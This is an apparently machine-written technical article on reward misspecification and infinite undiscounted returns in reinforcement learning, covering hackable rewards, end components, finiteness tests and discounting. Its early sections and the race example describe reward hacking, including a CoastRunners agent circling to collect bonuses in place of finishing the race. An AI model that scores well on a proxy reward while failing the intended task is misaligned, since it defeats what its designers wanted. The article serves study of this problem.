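# Reward misspecification and infinite undiscounted returns in reinforcement learning

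## Rewards, returns and the two ways they go wrong

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, calculated by a rule that a designer writes. The agent's objective is the sum of these numbers over time. This objective can be flawed in two ways before any learning starts. The designer may have written a rule that rewards behaviour nobody wanted, which researchers call reward misspecification. The sum may also have no finite value, because rewards keep arriving and later ones count as much as earlier ones. Either flaw can occur without the other. When both occur, the behaviour with the highest sum may never finish the task.

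### States, policies and returns

Researchers usually model reinforcement learning problems as Markov decision processes (MDPs). In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) write an MDP as $(S, A, T, I, R, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action, and $I$ gives the probabilities of the starting states. $R$ is the reward function, which gives the reward for each step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. "Markov" means that the present state contains all the information from the past that helps predict what comes next.

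A policy is a rule that fixes which action to take, or with what probability, in each state; $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. An agent that follows a policy produces a run of states, actions and rewards. The return is the sum of the rewards along one run:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1, and a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the undiscounted return, which is the plain sum of the rewards. Discounting is convenient because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states, the return is finite when $\gamma$ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded.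 If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, the return cannot exceed $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Unbounded rewards can still make the return infinite, for example if they double at every step and $\gamma = 0.9$.

Chance usually plays a part in what happens, so the same policy can give different returns on different runs. The value of a state is the return that a policy earns on average from there:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G \mid s_0 = s\,\right]$$

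Averaging over the starting states as well gives a single number for the whole policy, $J(\pi)$. An optimal policy maximizes $J(\pi)$.

An episodic task has a terminal state. Once the agent reaches it, at some time $T$, no more rewards follow, so the undiscounted return is $r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{T-1}$. Murphy gives the example of a chatbot conversation, whose length depends on both parties and is not known in advance. A continuing task has no terminal state, so its return is a sum of infinitely many rewards. Whether an episodic task actually ends depends on the policy, and this causes much of the trouble with undiscounted returns.

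### When a reward is wrong

When a designer sets an agent a task, the true reward, $R$, expresses what the designer wants, and the proxy reward, $\tilde{R}$, is what the agent receives. Whether the proxy is wrong depends on how the two rewards rank behaviours. Nearly every reward function in use differs numerically from the true reward, but that alone doesn't make it wrong. Doubling all the rewards, for example, doubles every policy's value without changing which policy is best.

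Skalse and colleagues make this precise. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the rewards put in opposite order:

$$J_R(\pi) < J_R(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\tilde{R}}(\pi) > J_{\tilde{R}}(\pi')$$

Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy assigns 1 to each. The proxy undervalues the bedroom and the kitchen but is harmless. Any two rooms together are worth more than any single one, so whenever the robot does better by the proxy, it also does better by the true reward. If the kitchen's true value rises from 2 to 3, the proxy becomes misleading, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (2) above the kitchen alone (1), although the kitchen is truly worth more (3 against 2.5).

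Even the harmless version values the attic and the kitchen equally, so a robot with time for only one room might pick the attic. This tie is also a difference in ranking, and Skalse and colleagues call rewards "equivalent" only if they order all policies identically. Such a tie is a mild defect, but reversals are dangerous because they let an agent gain proxy reward by giving up true reward. Scoring well on the proxy through behaviour that does badly on the true reward is usually called reward hacking.

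Reinforcement learning mostly takes for granted that there is a true reward, a number per step whose sum captures what somebody wants. This assumption is called the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the conditions under which it holds, starting from a person's preferences between possible histories and between lotteries over histories. Some reward function and some discount factor, which may vary from step to step, reproduce these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Under the fifth, putting the same step in front of two possible futures may shrink the preference between them, but only by a factor that depends on that step. Some quite ordinary goals violate the axioms. One example is "Make as much money as possible, provided expected harm stays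 below a limit", because mixing two plans with the same third plan can reverse the choice between them.

For preferences that pass, the theorem guarantees that a correct reward exists, but the designer still has to find it. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that builds the reward from comparisons. It requires a designer who can answer every comparison consistently, including those between finely weighted gambles. In practice, designers instead write down a formula that looks about right.

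### A race that need not end

A small example shows how a reward that looks about right can fail completely. An agent in a race has two options. It can finish, which pays 10 at once and ends the episode. Or it can circle, which pays 1 on the first step and 1 on every third step after that, forever. The designer wants the race finished, so the true reward is 10 for finishing and nothing for anything else. The extra 1 per lap is the designer's mistake, perhaps a bonus for passing a checkpoint that was meant to encourage movement along the track. (A real agent did something similar in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where, as Skalse and colleagues recount, it went round in circles collecting bonuses.)

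With $\gamma = 1$, finishing has a return of 10. After $n$ steps of circling the agent has collected

$$r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{n-1} = \lceil n/3 \rceil$$

that is, $n/3$ rounded up to a whole number. Circling draws level with finishing on step 28 and moves ahead on step 31. From there the gap only widens, and the undiscounted return of circling is infinite.

The obvious repair is a bigger prize. Suppose finishing pays a whole number $B$ instead of 10. Circling then overtakes it on step $3B + 1$, which for a prize of a million is a little past step three million. A larger prize postpones the crossing and can never prevent it, because $B$ is finite and the sum of the lap rewards is not. Making the lap bonus smaller is no better. At a thousandth of a point per lap, circling needs just over 10,000 laps to beat a prize of 10, and an agent that counts all future rewards equally loses nothing by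 taking that long. So the usual intuition about small errors, that a bonus of 0.001 next to a prize of 10 can safely be ignored, is simply false here. (It becomes true again with enough discounting: at the original numbers, finishing wins for any $\gamma$ below about 0.965.)

If the agent may leave the circle at the start of any lap, finishing after $k$ laps gives a return of $10 + k$. Each extra lap adds 1, so finishing one lap later is always better, and no plan that finishes is best.

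*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) describes a reward pattern that avoids infinite returns. The agent receives a positive reward only on reaching the goal, every other action has a zero or negative reward, and all rewards after the goal are zero. If the agent can reach the goal with certainty, any desirable run has a finite return without discounting. The race departs from this pattern only by giving positive rewards before the finish.

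### Infinite returns and wrong rewards come apart

In the race the two faults sit on top of each other, which makes it easy to take them for one. They aren't.

If a server should run forever, its controller can be given a reward of 1 for every second in which the server answers requests. This reward matches what the owner wants, and a controller that keeps the server up earns more than one that lets it crash after a day, which gets 86,400 points. But the good controller's return is infinite. The same problem arises in engineering. *Spiking Neural Networks for Communication Systems* (2026) treats allocating resources in a wireless network as a continuing task, and notes that the plain sum of rewards is ill-defined there because it could become infinite. Boutilier and colleagues describe an office robot that earns 10 on every step when no mail is waiting in the box or in the robot's hands.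 This reward is also sensible, but without discounting it adds up to infinity over an endless working life. With a discount factor of 0.9, they can bound the total for one sample run below 66.

A wrong reward with a finite return is just as easy to find. The cleaning robot with the undervalued kitchen can never collect more than 3 points. The race also has finite returns if a referee stops it after 300 steps. Circling until the end then earns 100 points and finishing at once earns 10, so the proxy still ranks the two in the wrong order. A prize of 101 for finishing would correct the order in this race, but no finite prize would do so in the endless one. The designer's mistake is present in both races, but the infinite return prevents the designer from correcting it with a larger prize.

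A return can diverge even if it doesn't grow without limit. If an agent loses 1 point for every step it spends looking for an exit that doesn't exist, its return falls without limit. Rewards that alternate between $+1$ and $-1$ give running totals of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which never converge.

### Diverging estimates are a separate problem

People who train agents also use the word "diverge" for something that happens inside the learning algorithm. An agent doesn't know the values of its states and has to estimate them. A common method nudges each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

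$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,\left[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\right]$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The target on the right contains another estimate, and this can cause trouble. If the agent keeps a separate entry for every state in a table, the method is generally well behaved for $\gamma$ below 1. Large problems have too many states for a table, so the agent uses a formula with adjustable weights, and then an update meant for one state shifts the estimates of others.

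Two states are enough to show the effect. Suppose every reward is zero, so every true value is zero. The formula uses a single weight $w$, estimating the first state's value as $w$ and the second's as $2w$, and the algorithm updates only on moves from the first to the second. Each update then multiplies $w$ by $1 + \eta(2\gamma - 1)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the factor is 1.08, and a hundred updates turn an initial estimate of 1 into about 2,200. The estimate diverges even though the return is finite and nothing is wrong with the reward.

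Q-learning, a widely used algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, carries the same risk. Murphy reports that it may diverge when it uses approximation, while methods that adjust the policy directly provably reach at least a local optimum for many common kinds of policy. According to *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025), most algorithms that learn discounted values also become less stable as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1. If rewards are bounded, the return is finite for every $\gamma$ below 1, so this instability comes from the algorithm and not from an infinite return.

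The two can look alike on a training plot. In the undiscounted race, an algorithm that works perfectly will keep raising its estimate for circling by 1 on each lap, because the return really is infinite. Someone who sees value estimates climb can't tell from the plot alone whether the fault is in the algorithm or the objective.

### Why infinity cannot rank policies

When the reward is right, an infinite return still ranks a good server controller above one that crashes, but it can fail to rank two good controllers. Suppose one keeps the server up without a break and earns 3,600 points an hour, while the other takes it down for a minute every hour and earns 3,540. Both returns are infinite, so the controllers are tied, and subtracting one total from the other doesn't help because $\infty - \infty$ has no definite value. An agent that maximises total return therefore has no reason to prefer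 the first controller, even though it earns 60 more points every hour. More generally, Boutilier and colleagues note that when the total is unbounded, any policy could be arbitrarily good or bad if the agent followed it for long enough.

One solution is to compare running totals instead of final ones. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if its expected sum over the first $n$ steps is at least as large for every $n$ beyond some point. This rule ranks the uninterrupted server higher, because its total is larger from the first outage onwards. But the rule can't rank a policy that earns 1, 0, 0, 1 over and over against one that earns 0, 1, 1, 0 over and over, because the lead changes forever. In the race, circling still wins, because its total is larger from step 31 onwards. A better way of comparing infinite sums can make a correct reward usable, but it can't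 fix a mistaken reward such as the lap bonus.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Mathematical proof can establish exactly when a sum diverges and which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged. But its conclusions hold for the model in the theorem, which usually assumes that the agent finds the best policy, and real agents often don't. Control theory, the engineering of steering machines and processes, studies much the same problem with costs in place of rewards. Control engineers have their own reasons to check both whether a system stays within safe limits and whether its total cost is finite, so their work is a good place to look for cases where only one of these is true.

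Neither can show what mistakes designers make in practice. To find those, researchers have to watch people give or write rewards and compare the result with what those people wanted. Such studies measure the errors but not what a capable optimiser would do with them.

Experiments with trained agents do show that, but they have to distinguish the effects of the reward from those of poor learning. Skalse and colleagues point out that learning algorithms often settle on policies that are far from optimal. Every experiment also stops after finitely many steps, so it can show an agent circling until the end, but the infinite return has to be inferred from the model. A language model's response has to stop somewhere, at the latest when it reaches a length limit, so its rewards have a finite sum even without discounting. Evidence from language models therefore bears mainly on wrong rewards.

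## When an undiscounted return is infinite: the proofs

The loop in the race gives a positive reward on every lap, so its total is clearly infinite. Chance makes it harder to tell whether a return is infinite, because a loop may give a positive reward on one lap and a negative reward on the next, and the agent may decide whether to leave after seeing how the last lap went. For MDPs with finitely many states and actions, the question still has a complete answer, which a computer can find quickly.

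### Where an agent can stay forever

In *Stochastic Shortest Paths and Weight-Bounded Properties in Markov Decision Processes*, Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues (2018) base the answer on end components. An end component is a set of states with some permitted actions in each. These actions never take the agent out of the set, and they let it reach every state in the set from any other. The agent can therefore stay in an end component forever, though other actions may let it leave. In the race, the track and the action of circling form an end component, and the agent can leave it by finishing.

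Under any policy, the states and actions that an endless run uses infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. The run uses all other states and actions only finitely often, so their rewards add up to a finite amount. An infinite total in a single run must therefore come from the rewards inside an end component.

What the total does there depends mainly on the best average reward per step that an agent can sustain inside the component.

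| Best average reward inside | What the agent can make the total do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Grow without limit | The race, at 1/3 per step |
| Zero, with gains and losses that come at random | Swing past any threshold, up or down | A fair coin that pays +1 or −1 |
| Zero, with every break-even loop summing to exactly zero | Stay within fixed limits | A switch that pays +1 when the agent turns it on and −1 when the agent turns it off |
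| Negative | Only fall in the long run | A corridor that costs 1 per step |

The average alone can't distinguish the coin from the switch. Suppose a policy keeps the agent circulating among the same states with an average reward of exactly zero. If the rewards around every possible loop sum to zero, the total stays bounded. If some loop has a positive sum, another must have a negative one, and chance decides which the agent takes next. The total then passes every threshold in both directions with probability 1. Baier and colleagues call a component of this second kind "gambling" and one with a positive average "pumping".

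### The finiteness test

Now give the agent a goal that it can reach from every state, and count only its total on arrival. Baier and colleagues compare all proper policies, which are those that reach the goal with probability 1. They prove that the best expected total is finite exactly when no end component lets the agent push the total past every threshold. A component like the race or the coin makes it infinite, and components like the switch or the corridor do no harm. (Their paper counts costs and looks for the smallest total, so its signs are the other way round.)

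To see why a harmful component makes the best total infinite, give the agent a target $R$. It heads for the component, which it reaches with some probability $p > 0$, stays until its total is at least $R$, and then walks to the goal. If the walk costs at most $E$ on average, the expected total is at least

$$p\,(R - E) + C$$

where $C$ covers the runs that miss the component and doesn't depend on $R$. The agent still reaches the goal with probability 1, and the designer of this policy can make $R$ as large as she likes.

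The converse is harder to prove because of loops like the switch, which an agent can go round forever without gaining or losing anything. Baier and colleagues remove these loops with the "spider construction". They pick one state of the loop as its centre, replace the circular moves with direct moves to the centre that carry the same total, and make every exit start from there. The agent can no longer circle, but it can still reach the goal with the same totals as before. Once all such loops are gone, every remaining end component has a negative average whatever the agent does in it. Staying in one forever therefore gives a total of minus infinity, and the best total is finite by an older theorem.

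The test follows the same steps. For each of the largest end components, an algorithm computes the best average reward by linear programming. If the average is positive, the best total is infinite, and if it is negative, the component is harmless. If it is zero, the algorithm examines a policy that attains it. If that policy's total fluctuates, the best total is again infinite. If its loops all sum to zero, the algorithm applies the spider construction and runs another round. Each round removes one state-action pair, so the rounds eventually end. The whole test takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

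Earlier work by de Alfaro had settled the question only where all rewards had the same sign. When the signs are mixed, deciding whether a component has a fluctuating policy that fixes one action per state is NP-complete in general, so probably no fast method exists. The finiteness test is not affected by this difficulty because it needs the answer only where the best average is zero.

A designer who has a full model of the task could run this test before training. It would flag the lap bonus in the race but not the undervalued kitchen in the cleaning robot's reward.

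### A fair coin with the right to stop

Problems can arise even when the average reward is zero, as the coin example shows. A machine tosses a fair coin repeatedly, and the agent gains 1 point for heads and loses 1 for tails. Before each toss, the agent may stop and keep its total. Suppose it decides to stop once it is $w$ points ahead.

To find its chance of getting there, first give it a floor, so that it also stops if it falls $L$ points behind. The game is fair, so with limits on both sides the expected total at the end is 0. If $q$ is the probability of reaching $w$ before $-L$, then

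$$q\,w - (1-q)\,L = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{L}{L+w}$$

With $w = 10$ and $L = 990$, the agent wins 10 with probability 0.99 and loses 990 with probability 0.01. Lowering the floor brings $q$ arbitrarily close to 1. With no floor, the agent reaches $w$ with probability 1, so its return is $w$. Since it can choose any $w$, the supremum of its expected return is infinite, and no choice of $w$ is best.

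With both limits in place, the agent needs $wL$ tosses on average, which is 9,900 in the example. Without the floor, the expected wait is infinite, even for $w = 1$, and the agent's debt can grow without limit. The agent also has to remember its running total, which can be any whole number up to $w$. Baier and colleagues describe a similar game in which no policy with finite memory can guarantee reaching the goal above a given threshold. In the coin game itself, an agent with finite memory that is sure to stop has a finite expected wait, so its expected total is 0. The expected total is also 0 for every policy if there is a deadline, such as the machine shutting down after a million tosses.

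Whether the coin game has an infinite optimum therefore depends on which policies are allowed and how their value is defined. Guillot and Stauffer (2017), in *The Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, call a policy proper only if it reaches the target in a finite expected number of steps. They prove that the problem has a finite optimum if the agent can reach the target from every state and no way of circulating forever has a positive average reward. The coin game meets these conditions, and its optimum is 0 because waiting for $w$ takes an infinite expected number of steps and so is not a proper policy.

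Liu and Koenig (2012), in *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning*, get 0 a different way. They define a policy's value as the limit of its expected total after $T$ steps, as $T$ grows. After any fixed number of tosses, most runs have stopped at $w$ and a few have large debts, which exactly cancel the gains in expectation. The limit is therefore 0, even though a run ends with $w$ with probability 1.

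These definitions suit different questions, and none of them is wrong. For an agent that will be run in practice, the coin game is much less of a worry than the race, because any deadline, spending limit or finite memory removes the agent's advantage in the coin game. In the race, the agent still circles under a deadline of 300 steps.

### Older models that keep the total finite

Long before there was a general test, researchers worked with models whose assumptions guarantee a finite total. In a stochastic shortest path problem, an agent incurs a cost at each step and tries to reach a target at the lowest expected total cost. Guillot and Stauffer trace the problem to Eaton and Zadeh, who introduced it in 1962 for games of pursuit. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis later gave the standard conditions: at least one policy is proper, meaning that it reaches the target with probability 1 from every state,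 and every improper policy has an infinite expected cost from at least one state. An improper policy therefore cannot be optimal, the lowest expected cost is finite, and some policy that fixes one action per state attains it.

If every step costs at least some fixed positive amount, as *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) assumes, every improper policy has infinite cost. Zero-cost loops break this condition, since an agent can stay in one forever without adding cost or reaching the goal. One remedy, which *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* (2020) adopts, is to add a small amount to every cost. Proper policies stay proper, and all others then have infinite cost. According to Guillot and Stauffer, Bertsekas and Yu shrink the added amount towards zero during the computation, and so find the best proper policy for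 the original costs.

Costs of both signs cause a further problem. Most algorithms rely on Bellman's equation, in which the best value of a state equals the reward for the next step plus the expected best value afterwards. According to *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2017), the best total cost need not satisfy this equation, even with finitely many states. The on-off switch shows how that can happen. Starting from "off", the running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and starting from "on" it goes −1, 0, −1, 0. Neither total converges. If we define the value as the highest level to which the total keeps returning, as Guillot and Stauffer do, the values are 1 and 0. If a fair coin decides the starting position, Bellman's equation gives $\tfrac12$. But the expected running total is 0 at every step, so the value is 0.

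Two other classical models restrict the sign of the reward. In a positive model, as Liu and Koenig describe it, no reward is below zero. The running total never falls, so it always has a limit, and the best value is finite if every policy has a finite value. In a negative model, no reward is above zero, and the best value is finite if at least one policy has a finite value from every state. The conditions differ because the agent chooses the best policy, so one policy with a finite value is enough to avoid an infinite loss, while one policy with an infinite value is enough to make the best value infinite. The race therefore fails the condition for a positive model, even though finishing at once returns 10.

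With mixed rewards, Liu and Koenig split each reward into a positive and a negative part and sum the two separately. The best value is finite if the sum of gains is finite for every policy and the sum of losses is finite for at least one. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The switch fails it, for example, because an agent that flips the switch forever collects infinitely many gains and infinitely many losses.

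Some problems don't need these precautions because every run has to end. In *Heuristics for Combinatorial Optimization via Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Davidovich, Shtern and colleagues (2026) turn problems like the travelling salesman problem into undiscounted MDPs. Each step adds a city to the route, so the number of steps is limited, and the only state a run can stay in forever is a final state that gives zero reward. They prove that value iteration, which applies Bellman's equation repeatedly, converges to the correct values here, although it may fail on undiscounted problems in general.

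Discounted problems also belong to this family. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) uses a standard reduction that replaces the discount factor $\gamma$ with a probability $1-\gamma$ that the run ends at each step, which makes every policy proper.

### What follows if every value is finite

Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, study the undiscounted setting because developers now often train language models with $\gamma = 1$. They assume that for every policy and starting state, the expected sum of gains and the expected sum of losses are both finite. This strict assumption rules out the coin, the switch and any corridor where an agent could wander forever while incurring penalties.

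Under this assumption, any state that an agent keeps returning to must earn zero reward. The proof is short. If a policy keeps bringing the agent back to a state, the expected number of visits is infinite. Any gain there, however small, would make the sum of gains infinite, and any loss would do the same to the sum of losses. So the agent earns its whole return in states that it eventually leaves for good. Since it visits each of these only finitely often on average, its value is an ordinary finite sum:

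$$V_\pi(s) = \sum_{s'} N_\pi(s, s')\, r_\pi(s')$$

Here $N_\pi(s,s')$ is the expected number of visits to $s'$ when the agent starts in $s$, and $r_\pi(s')$ is the average reward on a visit to $s'$. The sum runs over the states that the agent eventually leaves for good.

Even so, Lee and Ryu find two pathologies that discounting would exclude. In one, the value of a policy can jump when the policy barely changes. An agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or move to a final state for a reward of −1. If it always stays, its return is 0. If it moves with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, it is certain to move sooner or later, so its expected return is

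$$-\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \varepsilon\,(1-\varepsilon)^t = -1$$

for every $\varepsilon$ above zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the agent takes about 1,000 steps to make its mistake, but nothing in an undiscounted sum rewards it for the delay.

This matters for policy gradient methods, which improve a policy by small adjustments that raise its value. In deep learning, these methods usually give every action some probability. In the example, such an agent can never do better than −1, although 0 is possible. Lee and Ryu show that the value jumps only where some action has probability exactly zero. Among policies that give every action some probability, the value changes continuously, because the agent eventually leaves the same states for good under all of them. If no reward is negative, these policies can also come arbitrarily close to the true optimum.

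The other pathology is that an agent can know the optimal action values and always pick an action with the highest one, yet still not have an optimal policy. The optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose that an agent can wait for a reward of 0 or move to a final state for a reward of +1. Moving has an action value of 1, and so does waiting, since the agent loses nothing by waiting one step and then moving. An agent that breaks this tie in favour of waiting will do so at every step and receive no reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, waiting would have a value of 0.9 and the tie would disappear.

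As Lee and Ryu note, this means that methods like Q-learning can fail on undiscounted problems even if they estimate the action values almost perfectly. Someone who saw such an agent idle might well suspect that the reward was misspecified, although here it is correct.

### Taking the pit

Designers often give an agent a small negative reward at every step so that it reaches the goal quickly. But this favours any quick way of ending the run. Suppose that each step gives a reward of −1 and the goal is 20 steps away. A pit one step away ends the run and gives an additional reward of −5. Walking to the goal returns −20 and stepping into the pit returns $-1 - 5 = -6$, so the best policy is to step into the pit.

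The return is finite if the agent walks straight to either exit, and the fault lies in the reward, which ranks the pit above the goal. The agent would prefer the goal if it were fewer than six steps away, or if the penalty for the pit were greater than 19. If a locked door makes the goal unreachable, the only alternative to the pit is walking forever, which has a return of minus infinity. The agent would then take the pit even if the penalty were a million. The race has the same structure, except that its infinite return is positive.

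The same behaviour appears in the theory of AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe work by Martin and colleagues, who treat death as entering a state where the reward is always zero. If an agent's rewards are otherwise all negative, death gives it the highest reward available, so Martin and colleagues study the agent's suicidal behaviour.

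It is tempting to fix this by adding a constant $c$ to every reward. If a policy's runs last $\mathbb{E}[N_\pi]$ steps on average, and both this and its value are finite, its new value is

$$J'(\pi) = J(\pi) + c\;\mathbb{E}[N_\pi]$$

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step doesn't change the ranking of policies if all runs have the same length, because every policy gains the same amount. If two policies differ in average length, some value of $c$ will reverse their order. For example, if one policy's return is 3 points higher but the other's runs are 10 steps longer on average, any $c$ above 0.3 puts the second policy ahead.

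In the pit example the designer wants such a reversal. The goal has a higher return than the pit when $-20 + 20c > -6 + c$, that is, when $c$ is above 14/19 (about 0.74). With $c = 0.9$ the reward per step is −0.1, the goal returns −2 and the pit −5.1, so the agent prefers the goal. With $c = 1$ the reward per step is 0, and an agent that wanders forever gets the same return as one that reaches the goal. With $c = 1.5$ the reward per step is 0.5. The agent still avoids the pit, but it also avoids the goal, because walking back and forth in the corridor is now a positive-reward loop with an infinite return. The useful constants lie in the narrow band between 14/19 and 1, and a designer can find that band only by knowing how far away the goal is.

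Even with discounting, adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best if runs can end early. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment with a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a dangerous action that gives 2 but has an even chance each time of ending the run before the reward arrives. They weight the rewards by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing the safe action then has a value of 1, and always choosing the dangerous one has a value of 2/3. Subtracting 3 from every reward changes the rewards to −2 and −1 and the values to −2 and −1/3, so the agent now prefers the dangerous action. In a continuing task, where runs never end, the constant would shift every policy's discounted sum by the same amount and the agent's preference would not change.

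### Utilities without a limit

So far the agent has maximized the expected total reward. Liu and Koenig consider an agent that instead maximizes the expectation of $U(w)$, a utility of the total $w$, for example because it is averse to risk. This expected utility can be infinite even when every policy reaches the goal and every expected total is finite.

In their example an agent has two actions, and each reaches the goal with probability 1/2 per step. One costs 1 per step and the other costs 2, so the expected totals are −2 and −4. Now let $U(w) = -(1/2)^w$, which makes each further point of loss twice as bad as the one before. With the cheap action the agent arrives after $t$ steps with probability $(1/2)^t$ and a utility of $-2^t$, so its expected utility is

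$$-\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^t \left(\tfrac12\right)^t = -1 - 1 - 1 - \dots = -\infty$$

The action with the lower reward also has an expected utility of minus infinity. The agent therefore can't distinguish the two actions by expected utility, although the one with the higher reward leaves it better off however long the trip takes. Liu and Koenig conclude that a policy can count as optimal in such a problem without being the best one.

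Both actions have an expected utility of minus infinity because the utility of a long trip gets worse at least as fast as its probability shrinks. If each point of loss were only 1.5 times as bad as the one before, the lower-loss action would have an expected utility of −3 and the higher-loss action would still have minus infinity, so they would at least be ranked correctly. Liu and Koenig prove that this problem cannot arise in a negative model if utility falls at most linearly as losses grow and some policy has a finite expected total reward from every state.

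An agent that is uncertain about its whole environment faces a much more general version of this problem. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) considers an agent that gives some probability to every computable environment, as AIXI-like agents do, and has a utility function over its endless sequence of perceptions. If the utility is computable and has no upper limit, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If it also has no lower limit, the expected utility is always undefined. An undiscounted sum of non-negative rewards is a utility with no upper limit, because for any number, some computable environment gives a larger total reward.

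The proof again compares growing utilities with shrinking probabilities. Let $B(n)$ be the largest number output by any of the first $n$ programs in an ordered list of all computer programs. This sequence grows so fast that it exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each program that outputs a number, de Blanc constructs an environment that gives the agent at least that much utility. The probability of these environments shrinks at a computable rate, so utility times probability is at least 1 infinitely often. A sum with infinitely many such terms has no finite value.

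The result depends on the agent giving some probability to every computable environment, so the problem does not arise for an agent with a known, finite MDP. De Blanc suggests a smaller set of hypotheses as one solution, but regards a bounded utility function as perhaps the simplest. An earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), proves for a similar setting that a computable utility function has finite expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

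Bounds on utility make every policy's expected utility finite, but there may still be no best policy. Suppose that pressing a button at step $n$ has a utility of $1 - 1/n$ and never pressing it has a utility of 0. Every utility is between 0 and 1, yet pressing one step later is always better. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists for their general version of AIXI if the utility function is continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make almost no difference. The utility function in the button example is not continuous, because an agent that has waited a million steps can still end up with nearly 1 or with 0. A discounted sum of bounded rewards is continuous.

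## What discounting and averaging change, and what they leave wrong

Most of the infinite totals described so far arise because distant rewards count at full weight. A designer can give later rewards less weight, stop every run after a fixed number of steps, or compare policies by average reward per step instead of total reward. If rewards are bounded, each of these methods gives every policy a finite value. None of them corrects a wrong reward, and discounting can rank the wrong policy highest even when the reward is right.

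### The race with a discount

Suppose that no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size and that $\gamma$ is below 1. After $n$ steps the discounted total satisfies

$$\left|\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t r_t\right| \;\le\; r_{\max}\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}) \;=\; r_{\max}\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

The fraction comes from multiplying the sum in brackets by $1-\gamma$, which cancels everything except $1-\gamma^n$. The total also converges, because the rewards after step $n$ can add at most $\gamma^n r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. So neither the return on any run nor the average return can exceed $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that receives $r_{\max}$ at every step gets exactly this return, so the bound can't be lower.

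With the discount, circling in the race is worth

$$1+\gamma^3+\gamma^6+\dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^3}$$

This is about 7.0 at $\gamma = 0.95$ and 33.7 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Finishing is still worth 10. The two returns are equal when $\gamma^3 = 0.9$, or $\gamma \approx 0.9655$. The agent finishes if $\gamma$ is lower and circles if it is higher.

Discounting helps here in two ways. First, a large enough prize now makes finishing the better option; at $\gamma = 0.99$, a prize of 34 is enough. Second, there is always a best plan, because the value of leaving after any number of laps lies between the value of finishing at once and the value of circling forever.

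But the reward is still wrong. Below the threshold, the agent finishes only because discounting reduces the value of later laps, and only if the finish line is close enough. Suppose the line is seven steps away and the agent collects nothing on the way. Finishing is then worth $10\gamma^7$, and the agent finishes only if $\gamma$ is between about 0.80 and 0.95. Below that range the prize is discounted too heavily, and above it the laps add up to more than the prize. If the line is ten steps away, no discount factor makes the agent finish.

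### The horizon behind a discount factor

A reward keeps a tenth of its value after $n$ steps, where $\gamma^n = 0.1$, so

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln \gamma}$$

That is about 22 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 229 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox recommends converting such figures into seconds. His example is autonomous driving, where a step often lasts 100 milliseconds.

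| Discount factor | 10% of value left after | 1% left after | 0.1% left after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.19 s | 4.37 s | 6.56 s |
| 0.99 | 22.9 s | 45.8 s | 68.7 s |
| 0.999 | 230 s | 460 s | 690 s |

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a step every 100 milliseconds, a crash one minute ahead counts for about 0.25% as much as a crash now. The discount applies per step, so if an engineer shortens the step to 10 milliseconds and leaves $\gamma$ at 0.99, the delay at which a reward's weight falls to 10% shrinks from 23 seconds to 2.3.

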